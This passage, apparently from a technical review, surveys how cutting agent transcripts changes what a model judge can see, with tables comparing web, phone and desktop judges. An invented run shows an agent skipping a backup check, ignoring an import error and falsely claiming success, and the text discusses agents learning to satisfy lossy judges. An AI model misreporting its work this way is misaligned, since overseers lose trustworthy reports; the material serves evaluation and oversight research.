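# Truncating and pruning agent transcripts before a language model judges them

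## Agent transcripts, model judges and ways of shortening the record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or querying a database, then reads the result and decides what to do next. A run can take a few steps or thousands. The ordered record of a run is its transcript, also called a trajectory, trace or log. People don't have time to read transcripts in bulk, so evaluators give them to a second language model, the judge, which returns a verdict or a score.

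Often the judge does not get the whole transcript. A transcript can be too long for the model to take in, and a long one that does fit is expensive to process. Evaluators therefore shorten it by keeping only the last few steps, trimming what the tools returned, or passing on only a list of actions. The part of the transcript that the judge receives is its view, and the judge can at best guess at mistakes outside that view.

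### What a transcript contains

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, a study of coding agents, write the record as a sequence. With the symbols slightly changed, it is

$$\tau = (s, u, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_T, a_T, o_T))$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and $u$ is the user's request. Each triple is one step, consisting of the agent's reasoning $r_i$, its action $a_i$ (a tool call or a click, with its arguments) and the tool output $o_i$, which may be text, a web page or a screenshot. The transcript ends with the final reply, in which the agent tells the user what it did.

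Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define the log to also include the list of tools, the conditions under which the run stops and, once the run has ended, the grader's input, rubric and decision. They warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, since its instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the model's provider and partly from the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its prompts and tools.

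Part of the record may be lost before any evaluator sees it. The software described in Pydantic's *tool output limits* can shorten tool outputs while the agent is running. One mode stores the full output and lets the agent read slices of it, but the modes that truncate or summarize keep no copy. A log from a run that used those modes still matches what the agent saw, which is enough for judging its decisions, but nobody can later check it against what the tool returned. The judge in Datadog's *Trace-Level Evaluators* starts once a run has produced nothing new for three minutes and leaves out whatever arrives later, so if an agent waits five minutes for a slow build, the judge sees nothing that follows. A "full log" is therefore only the most complete record available in a given study.

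### What the judge has to decide

Evaluators mostly want to know whether a run succeeded, whether the agent broke a rule, or which step caused a failure. They use different parts of the record to answer each question.

Success is sometimes clear from the end state alone. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) use a judge to select good runs of a web agent as training data. They ask it whether the agent looped without making progress, whether it took unnecessary actions with side effects, how close to optimal the run was, and whether it succeeded. The question about success comes last so that the judge has to look for problems before it decides. The first two questions are about the agent's path, and a screenshot of the last page will rarely answer them.

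A judge needs to know a rule to decide whether an agent broke it. Kirgis and colleagues find that missing information of this kind often blocks log analysis in practice. They note that an evaluator who suspects an agent got its score by cheating needs the full set of instructions in the log. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Inspect Scout, a tool for scanning transcripts, removes system messages by default. Developers often put their rules in those messages.

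Finding the step that caused a failure is even harder. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "decisive" step, the earliest one that introduced the error behind the failure. The most obvious signs of trouble tend to come later. For example, a plausible but wrong argument in one tool call leads to error messages and failed retries, and a scorer that rates each step on its own tends to pick a retry as the cause. In one of the paper's test sets, 58 failed runs of a web-browsing system called Magentic-One, a run lasts 52 turns on average and the decisive error comes at about the sixteenth. A judge given only the last twenty turns of such a run would see the consequences of the error but not the error itself.

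### Why evaluators cut

A language model reads text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and its context window is the number of tokens it can read at once. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that work through thousands of actions and millions of tokens of reasoning, which is more than fits in the context window of many judges. Even below that limit, every token costs money. They concede that having a top model read million-token transcripts several times while the evaluator refines the rubric can be prohibitively expensive. But they argue that reading a run closely still costs less than producing more runs, because the judge passes over the record only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing history at every step.

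Cutting a transcript saves money, and it might also lead to better verdicts. Models make poor use of information deep inside a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

Most of a transcript's length comes from tool outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that they make up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. The share depends on the agent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AttnCompress*, measured 62.6% in their own coding runs, with 24.8% for actions, 8.6% for reasoning and 4% for the task description. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool outputs also take the largest share, and keep growing during the run, in real-world transcripts from newer models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2).

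Much of this text looks unnecessary for the agent's next move, but a judge may need some of it. Zeng and colleagues show an agent that opened a source file to inspect one function of about 15 lines and received more than 700 lines it had no use for. In an example from *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), one step takes up 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 are a list of tests that passed, and a rewritten version needs 259. In both examples, text counts as waste if the agent doesn't need it for its next move. A judge deciding whether the agent really ran the tests it mentions would want to see the list of passed tests, or at least a trustworthy line in its place.

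The same caution applies to the best-known evidence that tool outputs are dispensable. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced every tool output older than ten turns with a placeholder while the agent was working. Costs roughly halved in four of their five set-ups. The share of tasks solved rose from 53.4% to 54.8% with Qwen3-Coder 480B, well within the noise, and fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. So an agent can usually do without its old outputs, but it has already read and acted on them, and its later reasoning carries some of what they contained, whereas a judge is reading the record for the first time.

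### The cuts, one by one

Suppose the judge may read at most $B$ tokens.

*Head-only truncation* keeps only the first $B$ tokens of the transcript, and *tail-only truncation* keeps only the last $B$. Each takes one line of code, but the evaluator must still decide whether the cut may fall in the middle of a step and whether to restore the part that is always lost (the final reply after a head-only cut, the request after a tail-only one). When an agent's own context fills up, its scaffold may replace the earlier conversation with a summary and continue, which developers call compaction. Inspect Scout offers an option similar to tail-only truncation. A setting in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* gives the judge only the messages after the final compaction.

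*Dropping the oldest steps* means marking certain parts of the transcript as fixed, then repeatedly removing the earliest step that is not fixed until the rest fits the token limit. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do this with a limit of 8,192 tokens and never drop the task description or the step they are scoring. (Their scorer uses a model's internal activations and gives no written verdict, but its input length is limited like any other model's.) This method keeps the request and leaves every remaining step whole, but it assumes that old steps matter least. Zeng and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, at least for the agents themselves. They sampled 100 runs of a coding agent whose history a model had summarized, and in 40 of them the agent's attention shifted back to something the summary had presented as finished.

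With *start plus end*, the evaluator divides the budget between the two ends of the record and marks the gap. *StopLoss* (2026), a method for spotting doomed runs early enough to stop them, combines this with two other cuts. Its monitor receives at most three recent steps. The program first shortens each action, including its reasoning, to 700 characters and each tool output to 900. If the result still exceeds 1,600 tokens, it cuts text from the middle and marks the omission. It always keeps a header with the number of steps so far.

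*A cap on each tool output* keeps every step but limits how much of each output the judge sees. Zeng and colleagues mention that Trae Agent, a coding agent, clips outputs to a fixed size such as 16 kilobytes, though for its own use. The evaluator has to choose which end of the output to keep, which matters because many programs print their result last. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a more careful version. The program first condenses verbose outputs such as tables and error traces, then goes through the steps in order and replaces any text that repeats an earlier output with a short reference to it. It keeps the input, type and status of every step.

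*Removing tool outputs* is equivalent to capping their length at zero. The evaluator still has to choose what to leave in their place. A placeholder that gives the number of omitted lines, like the one Lindenbauer and colleagues use, at least shows that the tool returned something and how long it was. Inspect Scout's switch for hiding tool usage removes both the calls and their outputs, so an evaluator who wants to keep the calls has to write a filter.

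An *actions-only view* usually drops the reasoning as well. The template in Arize's *Agent Trajectory Eval* gives the judge the user's input, a description of the available tools and the ordered tool calls with their arguments, plus a reference sequence of calls if the developer has one. It omits everything the tools returned. An even shorter view contains only the request and the final reply. Another Arize recipe extracts these two as a first step and includes an explicit warning against mixing in tool outputs.

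Many real judges get a mixture. Lù and Reddy give their judge the goal, every action with its web address and the agent's reasoning, the final page as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the elements on a page) and the first and last screenshots. They leave out the pages in between, since a single tree can exceed 30,000 tokens. They also append a hint that describes what a successful result would look like. When they removed these hints and judged the runs again, the verdict changed for 632 of 2,968 runs. That experiment cut nothing from the transcript itself, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on material that someone preparing the judge's input might regard as optional.

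LangWatch and Inspect Scout both try to avoid permanently deleting any of the transcript. The judge described in LangWatch's *How Judging Works* receives the full trace if it is shorter than about 8,192 tokens. For longer traces, it receives an outline that lists each operation's name and duration and flags those that failed. It also gets two tools, one for opening an operation and one for searching the text, and by default it can use them up to ten times before it must give a verdict. Inspect Scout splits a long transcript into segments that each fit within 80% of the judge's context window, asks the judge the same question about each segment and combines the answers, for instance by reporting a fault if any segment contains one. Meridian Labs (2026) added this automatic splitting on 16 March, in version 0.4.20.

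An evaluator who cuts a transcript must also decide what to tell the judge about the missing part. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tells its outcome-only judge that unseen steps are not evidence of failure. By contrast, LangWatch instructs its judge to mark a criterion as inconclusive, not passed, if evidence for something the agent supposedly did is missing, and an inconclusive criterion fails the run. The first instruction should make the judge less likely to fault clean runs but more likely to miss hidden faults, and the second should do roughly the reverse. Two evaluators who make the same cut could therefore report quite different losses from it if their instructions differ.

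### An invented run

In this invented example, an agent has to copy a shop's customer records into a new database. The request takes 1,000 tokens, including its rules, one of which is to confirm that a backup exists before writing anything. The agent then takes 40 steps of 2,450 tokens each: 150 of reasoning, 300 of action and 2,000 of tool output. The final reply takes another 1,000 tokens, bringing the transcript to 100,000, of which 80% is tool output.

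The agent makes three mistakes. At step 6, it starts writing to the database instead of checking the backup. At step 20, an import command prints a long listing whose last line is an error message about 212 records the database rejected, and the agent moves on to the next table without mentioning it. In its final reply, the agent claims that it copied every record without errors. The error message is the only mention of the rejected records in the transcript.

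| View | Tokens kept | Skipped check, step 6 | Ignored error, step 20 | False claim in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 100,000 | visible | visible | visible, and step 20 contradicts it |
| Head-only, 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | visible | missing | missing |
| Tail-only, 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | missing | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |
| Oldest steps dropped to fit 20,000; request and reply fixed | 19,150 | missing | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |
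| First 10,000 and last 10,000, with a marker | 20,000 | missing | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |
| First 500 tokens of each output | 40,000 | visible | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |
| First 250 and last 250 tokens of each output | 40,000 | visible | visible | visible, and step 20 contradicts it |
| Tool outputs removed | 20,000 | visible | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |
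| Request and actions only | 13,000 | visible | missing | missing |
| Request and final reply only | 2,000 | missing | missing | readable, nothing contradicts it |

The false claim is difficult to catch because six of the views include it but omit the one line that shows it is untrue. The judge therefore sees a confident report of success and no evidence against it. Including more of the end of the transcript would not help unless the view reached back to step 20, which would take more than 50,000 tokens.

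To establish that an agent skipped a check, a judge needs every action up to the point where the check was due. Even if the tail-only view were extended back to step 6, it would not show whether the agent had checked the backup at step 3. The actions are enough to identify this fault, which is why the 13,000-token view does better on it than three of the four views that use their whole budget on one or two continuous stretches. But a list of actions without tool outputs can still mislead. If a database listing at step 2 had shown the time of last night's backup, the agent would have had its confirmation without running a separate command, and the judge would wrongly report a skipped check.

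Small changes in settings affect the result as much as the type of cut does. The two views with capped outputs both use 40,000 tokens, but only the one that keeps the end of each output includes the error message. In the start-plus-end view, changing the split from 10,000 tokens each to 16,000 at the start and 4,000 at the end would restore step 6.

Splitting the same transcript into segments of up to 20,000 tokens, without dividing any step, produces six segments. The first contains the skipped check and the third the ignored error, so a judge that reads all six has a fair chance of catching both. The final reply is in the sixth, and no segment contains both the claim and the line that refutes it. A combining rule that only checks whether any segment looked faulty would never compare the two. LangWatch's outline would keep the whole run available to the judge, but if the import command finished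 normally, with its error only in the printed text, the outline would carry no flag at step 20 and the judge would have to search for the error unprompted.

A judge might well miss the error message even when given the full log, where the message is one line in 100,000 tokens.

### Measuring what a cut costs

Researchers measure the loss by having the judge assess runs with known, labeled faults, using both the full log and the shortened one, and comparing its verdicts with the labels. Studies report different measures, and some of these can fail to show the damage done by cutting.

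In this section, a faulty run is the positive case. *Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean runs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of clean runs that the judge passes, so faulty and clean runs count equally even if one group is larger. Some studies treat success as the positive case instead, so their "recall" is the share of good runs that the judge passes.

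*Kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the judge and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if the judge gave out its verdicts at random in the same proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these measures rank two judges differently. Both judges read the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain a violation. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Accuracy is higher for B (90% against 85%) because most responses are clean and B wrongly flags fewer of them. Balanced accuracy is higher for A (81% against 75%). Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is higher for B (0.42 against 0.38).

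A third judge that flags nothing would score 91.7% accuracy on this set, more than either of the other two. When faults are rare, accuracy can therefore rise if shortening the transcripts hides every fault and the judge passes any transcript with no visible fault. Balanced accuracy would in that case fall to 50% and kappa to 0.

Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy for a further reason, which has to do with comparing agents. Let $x$ be the true share of faulty runs and $y$ the share that the judge reports. With recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

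$$y = R\,x + F\,(1 - x)$$

so if two agents differ by $\Delta x$ in their true fault rates, the judge reports a difference of

$$\Delta y = (R - F)\,\Delta x$$

A real gap of ten percentage points appears as about six with judge A and about five with judge B. Any cut that lowers recall without lowering the false-alarm rate by as much makes good and bad agents look more alike. The factor $R - F$ is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is $(J + 1)/2$. The formula assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for both agents. That is doubtful for cut transcripts, because the same budget removes more of the record when an agent's runs are longer.

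When each faulty run is an altered copy of a clean one, the same subtraction over the matched runs gives the *paired discrimination*. The *transport failure rate* is the share of verdicts correct on the original view that become wrong or missing when part of the record is hidden.

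## Web and phone agents judged from their last screenshots

When an agent works through a web browser or a phone, most of its tool outputs are screenshots. The last one often shows the result of the task, so many evaluators have kept only that one, or the last few. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to measure how much this harms the evaluator's judgments. Its agent, also called WebVoyager, worked on live websites such as Amazon and Google Flights for at most 15 steps. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, then received the task, the agent's final answer and the last $k$ screenshots, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Three people who could see every screenshot and action labeled 300 of the runs.

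| Screenshots shown | Agreement with people | Kappa | Runs judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last 2 | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last 3 | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| Full run | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

All four rows cover the same 300 runs, so the percentages can be converted to counts. When GPT-4V saw the full run instead of the last screenshot, it passed 175 runs instead of 143 and agreed with people on 256 instead of 226. This means it recognized 31 more of the successful runs and wrongly passed one more failed run. With only the last screenshot, then, it mainly missed evidence of success and so marked successful runs as failures.

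The choice of judge model mattered about as much as truncation. Claude 3 Opus had a kappa of 0.60 when given the full run, about the same as GPT-4V with the last two screenshots.

### Longer runs and selected screenshots

Fifteen steps is a short run for an agent. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks across 136 websites, and had at least two people label each run. They compared several judges, building each on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The table shows three of the judges' agreement with the human labels. Its last column covers only Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots.

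| Judge | What it reads besides the task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o4-mini, Operator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | actions, last screenshot | 79.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager's judge | all screenshots, final reply | 73.9% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | actions, selected screenshots | 83.6% | 85.7% | 83.7% |

Agreement fell steeply for the first two judges as Operator's runs got longer, but stayed fairly steady for WebJudge, the paper's new method, even at 80 steps. Xue and colleagues attribute one judge's decline to missing intermediate steps and the other's to too many screenshots.

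I̶t is hard to be sure about the overload.

WebVoyager's judge also reads the agent's final reply and never sees its actions. Xue and colleagues name false claims in those replies as a primary reason the judge passes failed runs. In one example, the agent Browser Use listed cars for sale as being near Kentwood, Michigan, when they were in places like Wisconsin and California. The judge's low agreement is therefore a poor measure of the effect of too many screenshots.

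Autonomous Evaluation and WebJudge make a cleaner comparison, since both read the actions. With GPT-4o, judging from the last screenshot did nearly as well as WebJudge on runs by SeeAct, an agent limited to 25 steps (84.7% agreement against 86.7%), but about ten points worse on Operator's runs (71.7% against 81.8%). Run length is probably not the only reason, because SeeAct saved screenshots of the whole page and Operator saved only the visible part, so Operator's last screenshot showed less of the page.

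WebJudge first has a model list the key points of the task, such as the location and rating for a restaurant search. The model then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, the model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and all the actions, and gives its verdict. The scoring step takes one model call per screenshot. Xue and colleagues also trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do the scoring, which cut the calls to a large model to two per run and brought agreement to 87.0%.

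WebJudge, which selects screenshots, was also the stricter judge in one comparison. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 web runs with expert labels and built a judge that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. With GPT-4o and the tree, 69.8% of the runs this judge passed were real successes, the highest share for any model judge they tested, and it found 83.1% of all successes. With the same version of GPT-4o on the same benchmark, 73.7% of the runs WebJudge passed were real successes, but it found only 71.2% of all successes. The stricter judge is therefore better suited to collecting good runs as training data than to measuring how often an agent succeeds.

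Lù and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge without the last page. With the last screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes, and it found 78.3% of all successes. With only the agent's reasoning and actions, those figures fell to 60.7% and 73.9%. The judge was better at spotting loops without the page, which makes sense because a loop is a pattern in the actions. It found 59.1% of looping runs without the page and only 18.5% with the screenshot, and 78.1% of its loop warnings without the page were right. It also found more side effects without the page (76.4% against 31.9%), but only about 7% of its side-effect warnings were right in either case, so it was mostly just warning more often.

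WebVoyager's judge is meant to see the whole run but keeps only the last 30 screenshots when there are more, according to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The judge introduced in that paper scores every screenshot against each success criterion separately and keeps the most relevant few for each. On 140 labeled runs, it passed 1% of the failures, compared with 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager's judge. When all three used GPT-5.2, the rates were 1%, 7% and 10%, though the two older judges then also rejected more of the successes than the new one did. Rosset and colleagues credit their way of selecting screenshots for the remaining advantage. But they also estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of their improvement in kappa, so it is unclear how much the screenshot selection contributed.

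### The last frame against 48 on a phone

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four people labeled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

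One of the six methods is Wang and colleagues' own simple judge. It receives the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spaced evenly over the run, each at most 600 pixels on its longer side. Only 12 of the 931 runs have more than 48 screenshots, so the judge sees every screenshot in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues then ran the same prompt with only the last screenshot, on every model except Qwen. They say they changed only the screenshots, so the judge presumably still received the list of actions.

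The counts in the last two columns of the table were calculated from the paper's precision and recall, which use success as the positive class.

| Judge model | Accuracy, last frame | Accuracy, 48 frames | Successes rejected, last frame → 48 | Failures passed, last frame → 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% | 88 → 24 | 63 → 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% | 59 → 18 | 76 → 67 |
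| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% | 61 → 33 | 100 → 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 100 → 69 | 82 → 61 |

Wang and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 to 7.0 points from the extra frames. The accuracies they list for GLM differ by 2.2 points, slightly below that range, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

The counts show the same pattern as WebVoyager's. Across the four models, the extra frames cut wrongly rejected successes from 308 to 144, but wrongly accepted failures only from 321 to 298. GPT-5-mini caught about 86% of the failed runs with either view, while the share of successful runs it rejected fell from 18% to 5% with the extra frames. An evaluator who cares only about catching failures would have lost almost nothing by showing GPT-5-mini a single frame. Claude is the exception, as it accepted 21 fewer failures with the extra frames.

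A judge can get most of this benefit without all 48 frames. GPT-5-mini reached 89.6% with eight evenly spaced frames, although that limit removed screenshots from 62% of the runs.

Even spacing and tail-only truncation can keep the same number of screenshots but lose different information. If a run has 30 screenshots and the limit is eight, tail-only truncation keeps only steps 23 to 30. Even spacing keeps about steps 1, 5, 9, 13, 18, 22, 26 and 30. Those will include anything that stays on the screen for five steps in a row, anywhere in the run, but will probably miss a confirmation message that appears for a single step.

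Because of such messages, Wang and colleagues also tried a sampler that favors frames around typing, app switches and similar events. With eight frames it scored 89.3%, no better than even spacing. They didn't test the last eight frames, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the spacing and how much from having eight frames instead of one.

They also varied the size of the screenshots while holding the total number of pixels constant:

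| Frames allowed | Share of original pixels per frame | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

For these runs, the table mostly shows the effect of legibility, not of the number of frames. Almost no run has more than 48 frames, so raising the limit to 192 in the last row added hardly any. But the judge saw the same screenshots at a quarter of the size, about 300 pixels on the longer side, and probably couldn't read some of the text.

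### What text adds to a few frames

Wang and colleagues tested adding text to three full-size screenshots per run. The interface text alone (a structured list of the elements on the screen) made little difference, moving Qwen from 84.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5-mini from 87.3% to 86.9%. Adding only the agent's reasoning left Qwen's score unchanged and raised GPT-5-mini's to 88.9%. With both, GPT-5-mini reached 90.1%, within a point of its score with 48 frames and no extra text. Differences of about a point mean little, since GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on 6 of 100 runs when the researchers repeated the test.

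Text can also make up for missing frames in other methods. The judge from AgentRewardBench, adapted for phones, gets the last screenshot, the interface text and a step-by-step summary of the run. It scored 86.1% with GLM and 87.2% with Claude, slightly above the 48-frame judge and statistically tied with it. With GPT-5-mini, however, it scored 82.8%, eight points below. A judge from the AndroidArena benchmark works almost entirely from actions and interface text and reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini, more than four points above the score with the last frame alone. (A later section looks at removing text tool outputs.)

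The wording of the prompt affected the score as much as removing the earlier screenshots did. A judge from the A3 benchmark, which also sees only the last screenshot, plus its interface text, scored 76.4% with GPT-5-mini. The simple judge scored 83.8% from the same screenshot. Its prompt states that an agent may complete the task midway and that later actions don't undo a success unless they reverse it. A3's judge scored 14 points below the 48-frame judge, but about half of that gap remains after the change of prompt, so the missing screenshots don't account for all of it.

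WebJudge did less well on phones than on the web. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 87.6%, three points below the simple judge, and used 20 times as many tokens. When a model can take in the whole run at once, selecting screenshots helps little and may drop the one that matters.

### Errors that remain with more screenshots

To see why judges fail, Wang and colleagues collected the runs that were misjudged by at least four of the five methods they had adapted from earlier benchmarks. They found 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 78 with Qwen. In these cases, GPT-5-mini mostly rejected good runs and Qwen mostly accepted bad ones.

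| Error | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Successes rejected* | | | |
| Too much weight on the last frame | The agent created a folder, then moved to another location | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar form of success | The task was to start a chat, and judges wanted a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Change that no screenshot shows | The agent queued songs but never opened the queue | 7 | 1 |
| No visible confirmation | No frame shows an account switched to private | 2 | 1 |
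| *Failures accepted* | | | |
| Violated constraint | The agent opened a parking lot, but not the nearest one | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent typed a note and didn't save it | 5 | 27 |
| Screen merely looks right | The agent found the flights but never named the cheapest | 8 | 17 |

Only two of the five methods restrict the judge to the last screenshot, so every run on this list was also misjudged by at least two judges with a fuller record. In the 12 cases of too much weight on the last frame, judges that had earlier evidence still relied on the end of the run, so truncation doesn't fully explain those errors. Errors caused by truncation alone are mostly absent from this list. They appear in the earlier comparison, where GPT-5-mini rejected 64 fewer successful runs once it had all the frames.

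Violated constraints can belong to either group. *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents a judge that gathers its own evidence, includes a phone run in which the agent chose a park even though a map had shown a nearer one 18 steps before the run ended. A judge that sees only the last ten frames cannot detect this. A judge that sees the whole run must still compare the distances, and two of the three judges in that example passed the run.

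Screenshots can't show a judge a change that never appears on screen, however many it sees. In another run from *VeriCUA*, an agent put songs into a playback queue in the right order, as the app's database confirmed, but both comparison judges marked the run as a failure. Both judges also passed a run in which the agent recorded three clips instead of the one video the user had asked for. Only the phone's media store showed the extra clips.

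*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) makes the limit formal. Let $Y$ be whether the task really succeeded, $S$ what the visible window contains, $O$ a screenshot of it and $f(O)$ the judge's verdict. If $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I(Y; f(O)) \le I(Y; S)$$

No matter how good the judge is, its verdict can't contain more information about whether the agent succeeded than the screenshots it was given. Adding earlier screenshots helps only if at least one of them shows something that the last one doesn't.

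*OpenComputer* (2026) gives an idea of how much screenshots leave out. Its judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions, picks the steps that seem to matter, looks at their screenshots and can request more. On 120 desktop runs, it matched the human verdict 95 times, while a program that checked the state of the applications directly matched it 113 times. Some of the 18-run difference may come from misread screenshots, but a judge that sees only part of a terminal, for instance, also has to infer the rest.

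### Long desktop runs and side effects

Phone runs rarely pass 48 steps, but the median run in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has 121. People rather than agents recorded these runs, on desktop computers. The tasks come in pairs that differ in one requirement, such as a logo with a triangle and a logo with a pentagon. Each recording counts as a success under its own instruction and as a failure under the other, so the failures look like finished, competent work.

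On such runs, the last screenshot did not help the judge tell valid runs from invalid ones. Given only the instruction and that screenshot, the judge accepted 41% of the valid runs and 43% of the invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%. The paper has no matching test with the full record. The judge appears to be Qwen 3.6 27B, which scored 77.6% on the harder part of the benchmark and 96.0% on the easier part when it received the screenshots and actions together. If so, keeping only the last screenshot lowered the score by something like 30 points or more, compared with 2 to 7 points on phones. Part of that difference comes from the benchmark's design, because ordinary agents often fail in ways that the last screen does show.

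Judges still made many errors when given a fuller record. The best judge, GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent that could open any screenshot, scored 80.9% on the harder part and opened an average of about 12 screenshots per run. When GPT-5.5 received the whole run at once, with smaller screenshots, it scored 68.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% with the whole run at once and 70.4% when it had to choose which screenshots to open. Lù and colleagues caution that these comparisons change several things together, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots.

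Harmful side effects were the hardest kind of failure to identify. In one run, the agent completed the user's request, but an update also went to a company-wide Slack channel, and Claude Opus 4.7 called the run a success. Across 232 runs with side effects, the ten judges that could open files rejected the run and named the right kind of error in 0% to 24.1% of cases. A judge that rejected a run but called the problem a misunderstanding also counted as wrong, so these figures don't show how often the judges accepted the runs.

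The overall results give a rough lower bound on how often the judges rejected runs with side effects. On the harder part, GPT-5.5 accepted about 30 of 301 invalid runs, and 107 of the 301 involved side effects. Even if all 30 were among those 107, it rejected at least 77 of them, or 72%. For Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted about 74 invalid runs, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 31%. So the best judge usually rejected runs with side effects, even if it rarely identified what was wrong. Rosset and colleagues argue that a judge needs a separate pass over the run to look for side effects, because nobody can list in advance every unwanted thing an agent might do.

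### Verdicts that rank or train agents

A judge that rejects too many successes can distort a comparison of agents. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark with the rates from human judgments. With GPT-5-mini, the A3 judge that sees only the last screen was off by an average of 14.2 percentage points, while the simple judge with 48 frames was off by 5.4. As with accuracy, part of the difference between the two judges is due to the prompt.

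They also trained a phone agent by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Each of the three judges supplied the rewards in a separate training run, and a rule-based checker supplied them in a fourth. The same checker then measured how many tasks each trained agent completed.

| Source of rewards | Accuracy of the rewards | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
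|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better, although the checker had an advantage because it also set the final test. All three judges saw up to 48 frames. The experiment varied the judge model but not what it saw, so it doesn't show how training on verdicts from the last screenshot would affect agents.

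GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 rejected more successes and Qwen accepted more failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its best point, though the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training. This hints that accepting failures harms training more than rejecting successes. If so, a last-frame judge might do less damage than its accuracy suggests, because the errors it adds are mostly rejected successes. But an agent that gets no reward for work it finished midway might learn to stop on whatever screen the judge tends to accept.

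## A support-desk experiment with judges that see only the final reply

Hadi Mohammadi built *trajectory-judge* to measure what a judge misses when it sees only the request and the final reply. This setup is the text counterpart of the last-screenshot views that Wang and colleagues tested on phones. Mohammadi scripted the agent and planted its mistakes, so every label is exact.

### The refund desk and its six faults

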